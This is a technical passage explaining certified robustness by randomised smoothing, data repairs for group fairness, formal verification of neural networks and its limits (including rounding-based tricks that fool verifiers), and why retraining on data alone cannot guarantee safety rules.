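### A guarantee from voting over noise

Randomised smoothing also adds randomness at prediction time, but in a way that allows a proof of robustness. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$. To classify an image $x$ with $g$, the computer makes many copies of $x$, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs $f$ on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

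Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that $g$ gives the same answer for every image within distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

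$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.2816 + 1.2816) \approx 0.64.$$

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. Moving an image by a distance $d$ moves the distribution of its noisy copies by $d$ too, and the winning class keeps a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, whatever $f$ is. In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the winning class's probability from 90% to about 75% at worst. At 0.64 the bound reaches 50%, and beyond that another class could win.

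The exact value of $p_A$ is unknown, so the computer estimates it from the votes. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then $p_A$ is at least about 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius shrinks to about 0.61. The formula is a theorem, but because $p_A$ is estimated, the certificate is a statistical guarantee, and it covers only one image. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, even if that answer is wrong.

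The radius is small by the leaderboard's standards. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of just under 3/255 to every value. Even if the network gave all 10,000 copies the same label, the radius at this noise level would be only about 1.6. More noise would allow a larger radius but make the copies harder to classify. A small radius also doesn't cover most rotations or fog, which move an image much further.

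Repairing the training data still matters because an ordinary network usually does badly on very noisy images, so its votes scatter and the radius is tiny or zero. Engineers therefore train $f$ on noisy copies of the training images, which raises $p_A$ and enlarges the radius. The theorem holds for any training method, dataset or random seed, though engineers must collect new votes for each network. Each certified answer takes thousands of runs of the network. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often either slow prediction considerably or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks.

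## Improving fairness by reweighting, removing or transforming records

Group fairness compares rates between groups, so an obvious repair is to equalise those rates in the training data. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised reweighing, a simple way to do this by weighting records.

### Reweighing

Suppose a lender's files cover 60 men, of whom it accepted 40, and 40 women, of whom it accepted 10. It accepted half of all applicants, so if sex and acceptance were unrelated, the files would contain 30 accepted men and 20 accepted women. Reweighing gives each record with sex $s$ and outcome $y$ the weight

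$$v(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

Each record's weight is the share of records with the same sex and outcome that would be expected if sex and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. For accepted men, the weight is $0.6 \times 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75$.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Accepted women | 10 | 2 | 20 |
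| Rejected women | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |

Both weighted acceptance rates are now one half. Reweighting always makes the rates equal, because multiplying $P(s,y)$ by the weight gives $P(s)P(y)$, in which sex and outcome are independent. In training, a mistake on an accepted woman counts 2.7 times as much as the same mistake on an accepted man.

Relabelling can produce the same balance. Here it would take 20 changes, with 10 rejected women relabelled as accepted and 10 accepted men as rejected. A method called massaging uses a preliminary classifier to pick borderline cases to relabel. Preferential sampling duplicates some records and drops others, which suits training programs that can't use weights.

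### Why balanced data can give unbalanced predictions

A network predicts from an applicant's features, and reweighing doesn't change how those features differ between groups. Suppose the lender's network sees only whether an applicant has a degree, and the 100 records divide like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 36 | 4 |
| Women with a degree | 7 | 3 |
| Men without a degree | 4 | 16 |
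| Women without a degree | 3 | 27 |

Before reweighing, the lender accepted 86% of applicants with degrees and 14% of the others, so the most accurate rule is to accept everyone with a degree and nobody else. After reweighing, the figures are 84% and 18%, and the same rule is still the most accurate. It accepts 40 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women, the same unequal rates as in the original files.

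Reweighting records can also stop working when a network is large enough to fit every training record. Its loss on each record is then close to zero, so doubling that loss makes almost no difference.

Photographs are harder still, because nobody can list the features that reveal a person's group. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that identifies sex from a picture of the retina, which people can't do. They argue that balancing the data often leaves such correlations in place, so they edit the network's weights instead.

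Equal numbers of examples don't produce equal errors either. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training photographs in every class, yet Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, found that one network confused cats and dogs 8.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the next most confused pair of classes. They developed five repairs, most of which put extra weight on the confused classes during retraining. In each of six test settings, at least one repair greatly reduced the targeted errors with little loss of overall accuracy. However, they required only a 25% drop in the error to count a repair as successful.

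Reweighting can also shift errors onto a smaller group when the condition being predicted is truly more common in that group, as *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations. If the labels instead undercount a group's true cases, for example because doctors screen its members less often, the same reweighting may correct an existing harm. A lender or hospital therefore needs to know why the rates in its data differ between groups before it equalises them, and the records alone may not show the reason.

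### Removing the records behind unfair decisions

Reweighing gives every accepted woman the same weight, whether or not the lender judged her fairly. In *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, Verma, Ernst and Just (2021) look for the individual records that make a network unfair. They generate random pairs of people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as race, and find the pairs in which the trained network treats the two people differently. In each of these pairs, they assume the network was unfair to the person whose decision it was less confident about. They then use influence functions to rank the training records by how much each contributed to these decisions. They remove the top 1%, retrain the network and measure its unfairness again, repeating this until unfairness stops falling.

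One example uses seven past loan decisions, including one in which a bank refused a black applicant with a high income. A network trained on all seven gave the two applicants different decisions in 181 of 700 test pairs. Removing the refusal from the training data reduced that number to one. The next candidate for removal was the record of a black applicant with a high income who got a loan. Removing that record as well raised the share of unfair pairs to 16%, so the algorithm kept the record.

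Verma and colleagues ran eight experiments on six real datasets, including income, credit and reoffending records. They trained 240 small networks for each method and picked the one with the fewest unfair pairs. The averages were:

| | Pairs treated differently | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4.7% | 81% | 21 points |
| Deleting the sensitive column | 0% | 85% | 13 points |
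| Preferential sampling | 0.15% | 77% | 11 points |
| Removing biased records | 0% | 87% | 13 points |

Simply deleting the sensitive column also achieves 0%, which makes the result for record removal less impressive. A network that doesn't receive race as an input must give the same output for two people who differ only in race, so its 0% is guaranteed for every pair and every random seed. The 0% for record removal was measured on random pairs, using the best of 240 networks. A stricter test also counted pairs whose numerical features differed by up to 10%. On that test, removing records left 0.65% of pairs unfair, compared with 1.2% for deleting the column and 5.6% for no repair. A rival method that learns a new representation of the features left 0.24%.

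The accuracy figures are more doubtful. Before measuring accuracy, Verma and colleagues removed every test record that their own method had flagged as unfair in any of the 240 runs. They reason, sensibly, that a network shouldn't get credit for reproducing biased decisions. But the largest dataset records whether people earned over $50,000, which is a fact rather than somebody's decision. On that dataset, accuracy rose from 80% to 92%, and some of the rise may have come from deleting difficult but correct test records.

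The networks were also tiny, with at most 32 neurons in one hidden layer and 12 in the other. Influence functions become less reliable as networks grow, so the ranking could be much worse for a large one. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) reports that several recent influence functions were slower and less effective than its own method for a related task. That method looks for a few label changes in the training data that would reverse the network's decision about one person after retraining. It audits individual decisions and doesn't try to make the whole network fair.

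Removal can also improve a fairness score by deleting every member of a small group, which leaves no gap to measure, as Duong and Conrad (2024) point out in *Trusting Fair Data*. They require every group to remain in the data and offer users a range of subsets that trade fairness against the number of deleted records. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, avoid retraining. They estimate what the classifier would have been without selected records and adjust it to match, so their method is partly a model repair.

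### Transforming the features

None of these methods stops a network from using features that stand in for sex or race. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) change the features themselves. Their target comes from US employment guidelines, under which the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the other group's rate. For the lender above, with rates of 25% and 67%, the figure is 37.5%.

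Their repair works on one numerical column at a time. It finds each person's rank within their own group, then replaces their value with one between the two groups' values at that rank. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups' scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The repair keeps the order within each group and doesn't change the labels.

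If the repair is perfect, it comes with a proof. Write $S$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the original features and $\tilde X = T_S(X)$ for the repaired ones, where $T_S$ is the transformation for group $S$. Suppose $\tilde X$ has the same distribution in both groups. Take any classifier $g$ that sees only $\tilde X$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that it accepts. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
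P(g(\tilde X)=1 \mid S=0) &= P(\tilde X \in A \mid S=0)\\
&= P(\tilde X \in A \mid S=1)\\
&= P(g(\tilde X)=1 \mid S=1).
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step is the assumption, and the other two are the definition of $A$. Nothing in the argument depends on how $g$ works, so it covers a deep network of any size, trained with any seed on any labels. (A parallel argument protects privacy when the noise goes into the records before training.)

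### Joint repair by optimal transport

Repairing each column separately may not make $\tilde X$ independent of the protected attribute. Suppose repaired income and savings each have the same distribution for men and women, but men with high incomes have high savings while women with high incomes have low savings. A model that uses both columns can then often infer sex, even though neither column alone carries any information about it.

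Optimal transport repairs all the columns at once. It moves one cloud of points onto another in the way that minimises the total movement, usually measured as the sum of squared distances. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) move both groups to a distribution between them, the Wasserstein barycentre, and show that this choice minimises an upper bound on the accuracy lost.

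If the groups are the same size, the method pairs each woman with a man and gives both the average of their features. If the sizes differ, the groups match exactly only if some records are split into several weighted copies. One person can then have several repaired versions, and a classifier may accept some and reject others.

Del Barrio and colleagues tested the repair on five numerical features from US income records. Before repair, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, gave women positive predictions at 0.496 times the rate for men. Repairing each column separately raised this ratio to 0.94, and repairing the columns jointly, with splitting, raised it to exactly 1. For a random forest, another classifier, the ratio was 0.484 before repair, 1.09 after separate repair and 1 after joint repair.

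### What the guarantee requires

In that experiment, Del Barrio and colleagues trained the classifiers on unrepaired data and transformed only the test inputs. The acceptance rates were still equal, as the proof requires. The guarantee therefore comes from transforming the inputs the network receives when it makes a decision. Repairing the training set may help accuracy, but it isn't enough for fairness. Suppose a network learns from the repaired test scores to accept anyone above 500. If the scores are bell-shaped, it accepts 37% of each group when given repaired scores, but 69% of women and 2% of men when given raw scores.

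Transforming inputs at deployment causes two problems. The first is that optimal transport computed from a dataset specifies new values only for the people in that dataset. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, extend the transformation to new people, assuming they come from the same population. They tested it on German credit records with three classifiers, comparing borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. Fairness improved for at least one of the three, and accuracy didn't change. The theorem guarantees equal rates for every classifier only if every feature is independent of age, and they had transformed only the size of the loan.

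The second problem is that $T_S$ differs between groups, so applying it requires knowing each applicant's sex or race. Feldman and colleagues explain that US law calls a decision based explicitly on group membership disparate treatment. A repair for one kind of discrimination might therefore count as another. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) seeks a single transformation for everyone, assuming that the data are a fair sample of the population.

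Engineers also can only estimate independence, so in practice a theorem about distributions gives a statistical guarantee. The ratio of exactly 1 applies to the test sample on which del Barrio and colleagues computed the repair. For the wider population, their 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.905 to 1.095 for logistic regression and from 0.886 to 1.114 for the random forest.

An imperfect repair still limits unfairness if the remaining difference between the groups is known. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two groups' repaired distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. The inputs that a classifier accepts are one such set, so its acceptance rates for the two groups can differ by at most $d$. If $d = 0.05$ and a classifier accepts 25% of the disadvantaged group, it accepts at most 30% of the other group,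 so the ratio of the two rates is at least 0.83.

Measuring $d$ is difficult when there are many features. Feldman and colleagues test a dataset by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns. If even the best possible classifier fails, no decision based on those columns can break the 80% rule. But if one particular classifier fails, another might still succeed, just as an image classifier that withstands four attacks may not be robust to others.

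These methods also need numeric columns. Feldman and colleagues dropped all unordered categories, such as occupation, from their experiments. When Verma and colleagues applied a version of the repair to their own datasets, the average gap in acceptance rates was 22 points, compared with 21 without it. Most columns in several of those datasets held categories, which may explain why the repair failed.

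### What fairness costs, and what it leaves out

The loss of accuracy varies widely. On a score where guessing gets 50%, Feldman and colleagues found that full repair lowered the result from about 74% to 72% on US income records, and from about 72% to 50% on German credit records. In del Barrio and colleagues' experiment, joint repair raised the error of logistic regression only from 20.6% to 20.8%, but that of a random forest from 16.8% to 20.5%. The random forest had probably relied more on the differences between men and women.

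A partial repair sacrifices less accuracy. Feldman and colleagues move each value only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its repaired position. Del Barrio and colleagues found that if the groups start far enough apart, a 95% repair of this kind can still leave them perfectly distinguishable. They instead repair each record completely with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leave it alone, which guarantees that the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most $1-\lambda$. To meet the 80% rule with logistic regression, they needed $\lambda = 0.3$ with their random method, for an error of 20.7%, and $\lambda = 0.55$ with Feldman and colleagues' method, for an error of 21.4%.

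Equal acceptance rates don't imply equal error rates. Suppose the lender's original labels were all correct, so that 40 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women would repay a loan. If the lender accepts half of each group, 30 men and 20 women, it must refuse at least 10 men who would repay and accept at least 10 women who wouldn't. At best, it accepts 75% of creditworthy men and all creditworthy women. Several measures of group fairness conflict in this way except in special cases.

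If the labels are biased, this calculation is wrong. Perhaps 20 of the women would have repaid their loans as reliably as the men, and the lender refused half of them out of prejudice. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that accuracy and fairness scores computed from biased data are themselves biased, and that on unbiased data the two goals can support each other. This is plausible, but someone has to establish what unbiased data would look like.

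Individual fairness isn't guaranteed either, and feature transformation can destroy it. In the test-score example, a man and a woman who both score 500 get repaired scores of 625 and 438. With a pass mark of 500, he passes and she fails, although their records differ only in sex. A method called ProF instead edits a trained network's weights to guarantee individual fairness.

### Causal repair

Some differences between groups may be acceptable. If a job requires a degree, an employer might want to remove the effect of sex on hiring but keep the effect of the degree. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) transforms features so that they are independent of the protected attribute among people who share another attribute, such as having a degree.

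Babak Salimi, Luke Rodriguez, Bill Howe and Dan Suciu took a causal approach in 2019. The user lists the attributes that may legitimately influence a decision. Their system adds and deletes records until the outcome is independent of all other attributes among people who match on the listed ones.

In the lender's files, 90% of men and 70% of women with degrees are accepted, compared with 20% of men and 10% of women without degrees. Suppose the user allows decisions to depend on degrees. Adding records of two accepted women with degrees, and deleting those of two rejected women with degrees and 15 rejected women without, would raise the women's rates to match the men's. Overall, the repaired files would still show 67% of men and 48% of women accepted, because a larger share of the men have degrees. The guarantee for a trained classifier also assumes that it reproduces the probabilities in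 the repaired data, which a deep network may not do.

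## How a trained network is proved to satisfy a property, and where proof stops

Engineers who want to prove that a deep network satisfies a property usually try to do so after training, when the weights are fixed, because nobody can reliably predict what the network will learn from repaired data. Most properties cover too many inputs to test one by one, so a verifier calculates with ranges of values instead.

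### Interval bound propagation

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

ReLU, a standard component of deep networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a safety rule requires $y \le 0.6$. Up to $x = 0.5$, the second unit is zero, so $y = x$. When $x$ is larger, $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 0.5, so the rule holds.

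Interval bound propagation carries the range of the input through the network one operation at a time. If $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, then $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 0.5]$. The largest difference these ranges allow is $1 - 0 = 1$ and the smallest is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, so the method puts $y$ in $[-0.5, 1]$. That range contains every output the network can produce, but it also contains values above 0.6, so the method can't prove the rule.

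The upper bound of 1 is too high because it combines $h_1 = 1$, which needs $x = 1$, with $h_2 = 0$, which needs $x \le 0.5$. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same $x$. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem and note that it can greatly inflate the bounds of complicated functions. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses an extreme case as a test. Its "TwinStream" networks run two identical copies of a network on the same input, subtract one result from the other and add a positive constant. The output always equals the constant, but bounding the two copies separately can't even prove that the output is positive.

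### Splitting the problem

The verifier can easily prove the rule if it splits the input range at 0.5 and keeps formulas instead of intervals. On the left half, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x \le 0.5$. On the right half, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x - 0.5$, so $x$ cancels and $y = 0.5$.

Splitting without formulas also works, but slowly. On a piece of width $w$ in the right half, plain intervals give $y \le 0.5 + w$, so proving $y \le 0.6$ takes five pieces and proving $y \le 0.501$ takes 500. Cutting each input of a five-input network into 500 pieces would produce about 31 trillion boxes to check.

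Formulas can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. Over the whole range, $h_2 \ge \alpha(x - 0.5)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and therefore

$$y \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5) \le 1 - \alpha/2.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 1, as before, but with $\alpha = 1$ it is exactly 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes straight-line bounds of this kind by gradient ascent. In a real network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up over thousands of units, so the verifier usually has to split as well.

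Branch and bound combines the two ideas:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the current set of inputs.
2. If the bounds prove the property there, discard that set.
3. If a search finds a counterexample, stop.
4. Otherwise, split the problem in two and start again on each part. The split can halve an input's range or separate the case where one ReLU's input is positive from the case where it is negative.

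Once every ReLU has a known sign, the network is just a linear function, and standard methods can settle the question exactly. A network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ sign patterns, so the procedure must finish eventually. In exact arithmetic this makes it both sound and complete. Interval bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true property, as it did above. (Some repair methods put the counterexamples back into training, or use the bounds to edit weights.)

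A tool can also settle cases by giving up soundness. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, looks for extremes, and reports that a property holds if those it finds don't violate it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 55 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 437 when they allowed for tiny rounding differences.

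Tighter bounds settle more cases without this risk. *NNV* (2020) compared three sound methods on one safety rule for the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The method with the loosest bounds proved the rule for 2 networks, the next for 19 and the tightest for 29. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with a limit of about two minutes per task. Ladner and colleagues report that the original attempts took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

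### Why some cases take so long

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks, as does a benchmark by Edoardo Manino in the 2026 competition.

Suppose a puzzle asks for true or false values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and other variables that satisfy many conditions, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. One ReLU can test the condition:

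$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

If every input is 0 or 1, this quantity is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails. To rule out values in between, the network also computes $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each input $x$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. A set of input values that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle. Proving that no such set exists proves that the puzzle has no solution, so a verification method that was fast for every network could also quickly determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

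This result is about the worst case. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) sign patterns, but good bounds rule out nearly all of them at once. Four tools settled all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won in 2025, settling 2,575 of 2,699 tasks (95%). The 2026 main track included several benchmarks that had been in a separate, less widely attempted track the year before, so the slightly lower share doesn't mean that verifiers got worse. On a set of CIFAR-100 image classifiers that appeared in both years, the share of tasks α,β-CROWN settled rose from 64.5%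 to 80%.

The overall figure is flattering, because almost a third of the tasks came from safeNLP, a benchmark with tiny text classifiers. Without those tasks, the winner's share is 91%. Its results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
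| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on 77 tasks with vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, where every colour value could change by 1/255. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, which makes them harder to bound.

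The organisers of each benchmark choose its tasks, so these percentages don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images. For the transformers, they removed images that simple bounds could handle and images for which a strong attack could find counterexamples. Even VGG-16 has only about a seventh as many weights as VaultGemma, a small language model.

### Networks built for verification

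Certified training makes a network easier to verify by adding the verifier's bounds to the loss, so that the network learns weights that keep those bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the better of two networks was provably robust on 35.49% of test images and classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained network does much better on both measures, though its robust accuracy is only an upper limit. With changes of up to 2/255, the better certified network was provably robust on 66.04% of test images and classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly.

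Even these networks can be slow to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases unsettled. For one wide network, it proved robustness on 60.28% of images and ran out of time on another 14.33%, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. The tool ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. *VNN* (2023), by contrast, adjusts a trained network to make verification easier. On handwritten digits and two medical datasets, verifiers then proved robustness substantially more often and faster, with no major loss of accuracy. This method repairs the model itself. Repairing only the data gives less control over how easy the resulting network is to verify.

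### Mistakes in the proof

Verifiers are complicated programs, and eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

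A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex, an early verifier, produced false counterexamples for two safe ACAS Xu networks because of a rounding bug.

A false proof can go unnoticed. In a competition between verifiers, the tool ACT returned proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether they are, because its organisers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. ACT gave 10 wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The competition's organisers eventually want to require every verifier to output its proof, which would let a separate program check each step.

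### Real numbers and real computers

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers bound what a network would compute with exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, because the format has no room for the extra 1, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The order depends on the computer's hardware and software, and even on how many inputs it processes together.

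Szász and colleagues built an attack by hiding a sum of this kind inside a digit classifier, as a switch that makes the network give wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classified 98.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time but 0.11% when it handled one.

They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the switch that depended on precision. Of the three switches that depended on the order of addition, all ten configurations caught the easiest and missed the hardest, though the hardest never went off in any environment they tried. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already found cases showing that two verifiers were unsound.

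An honestly trained network contains no such switch, and rounding should rarely matter unless two answers are almost tied. But near-ties do occur, and in 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark that year, with proofs for 190 of 200 tasks. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, they counted 19 of those proofs as wrong and NNV's score fell to zero.

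In 2026, every counterexample was run in one fixed software environment. This makes the scoring reproducible, but a counterexample could still give a different result on another computer.

Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if its computer always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which they suspect is itself NP-hard. A hospital that wants its proof to apply to the software it uses would therefore need to keep the hardware and settings fixed, and verify again if either changes.

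### What the property leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in the stated set. In MetaRoom, an indoor-robot benchmark, the winner proved that classifiers recognise objects correctly under tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A robot driving across a room leaves that set almost immediately. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which introduced one of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues later fooled, warns that malicious actors might try to persuade regulators that such proofs cover the disturbances a system meets in real use.

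Many important requirements have no formal version. "Brake for every pedestrian" is clear to a driver, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Benchmark designers often substitute a property they can define, so the proof applies only to that property.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how much this can change the claim. One of its two classifiers detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. For each such question, the designers generated reworded versions, used a separate language model to convert each version into a point with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box containing all these points. The property requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box as this kind of question.

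A proof covers any rewording that falls inside the box, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples in the table may not be real failures. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

Other benchmarks use another neural network to define the property. One tests an image generator that draws a road with a car at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the estimate is close to the request. If the second network misjudges distances, the picture can be wrong even though the proof is valid. Another benchmark checks the stability of a drone's controller, but replaces the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate them.

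A proof also applies to only one set of weights. A network trained on repaired data can be proved to satisfy a property, but it must be verified again after any retraining, even on the same repaired data.

### Proving more than robustness

To prove individual fairness, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network, $f(x, s_1)$ and $f(x, s_2)$. Plain intervals fail here because they bound each run separately. Even if a network ignores sex completely, so that the two runs always agree, the separate bounds would still allow a difference. The competition's format for writing properties couldn't describe two runs of one network until 2026, when a new version made this possible.

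Individual fairness also has to hold across the whole input space. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) described verification of such global properties as "still a long way from being practical", and offered a method for classifiers that use tabular data. *Fairify*, by Biswas and Rajan, checks individual fairness with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)* describes a module for the NNV verifier that gives a network a score for verified fairness. The module proves fairness for all inputs within stated bounds, but its guarantee does not cover applicants outside them.

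Anahita Baninajjar's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decision Making* (2026), brings robustness, fairness and privacy leakage into one framework. It treats each as an optimisation problem about how far a network's outputs can move when inputs, models or datasets vary. In simplified form, the three problems might look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
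\text{robustness:}\quad & \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r}\ \big[f_j(x') - f_y(x')\big]\\
\text{fairness:}\quad & \max_{x,\,s_1,\,s_2}\ \big|f(x, s_1) - f(x, s_2)\big|\\
\text{privacy leakage:}\quad & \max_{D'}\ \big|f_{\mathrm{Train}(D,s)}(x) - f_{\mathrm{Train}(D',s)}(x)\big|
\end{aligned}$$

Here $f_y$ is the score for the correct class, $f_j$ the score for a wrong one, and $D'$ any neighbour of $D$. A verifier doesn't need to solve these problems exactly. If it can show that the first maximum is below zero for every wrong class, the network is robust at $x$. In the privacy problem the dataset varies, so a proof needs bounds on the training process. Even a small maximum wouldn't prove differential privacy, because it covers only the neighbours of $D$.

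The aim of the thesis was to understand when models are reliable in uses such as healthcare, according to *Anahita Baninajjar*, a profile by Lund's engineering faculty, LTH. The thesis develops a way to tighten straight-line bounds layer by layer without trying every pattern of ReLU signs. It also compares two versions of a network on the same inputs and finds that bounding them together gives strictly tighter guarantees than bounding each alone, for much the same reason that keeping $x$ in the formulas helped with $h_1 - h_2$. After a repair, an engineer could use this comparison to prove that the new network still behaves like the old one on inputs where the old one was right.

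For fairness, the thesis defines a bias that persists throughout a small region around an input, and penalises it in the training loss. Its privacy result is less encouraging because, in models personalised to individual patients, the features that made a network robust could also encode patterns specific to a patient. An attacker could use these patterns to work out whose data had trained the model, without seeing any training records.

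## Enforcing safety rules by retraining on counterexamples or editing weights

Retraining changes a network's weights, and a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. A repaired dataset can't replace that proof by itself, because a finite dataset can guarantee a safety property only if something else limits how the network behaves between the training points.

### Between the training points

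Suppose a rule says that the output $y$ must not exceed 0.6 for any input $x$ between 0 and 1. The training set has 101 records, at $x = 0, 0.01, 0.02$ and so on up to 1, and the correct output for each is 0.5. This network fits all of them exactly:

$$y = 0.5 + 100\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.502) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.505) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.508)\big]$$

The bracket is zero except between 0.502 and 0.508, where there are no training records. At $x = 0.505$ the output is 0.8, which breaks the rule. A new record at 0.505 would expose this spike, but three more ReLUs could create a narrower one between 0.505 and 0.51. The same construction works for any finite dataset, so a perfect fit to the data never guarantees that the network follows the rule, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce a spike this sharp.

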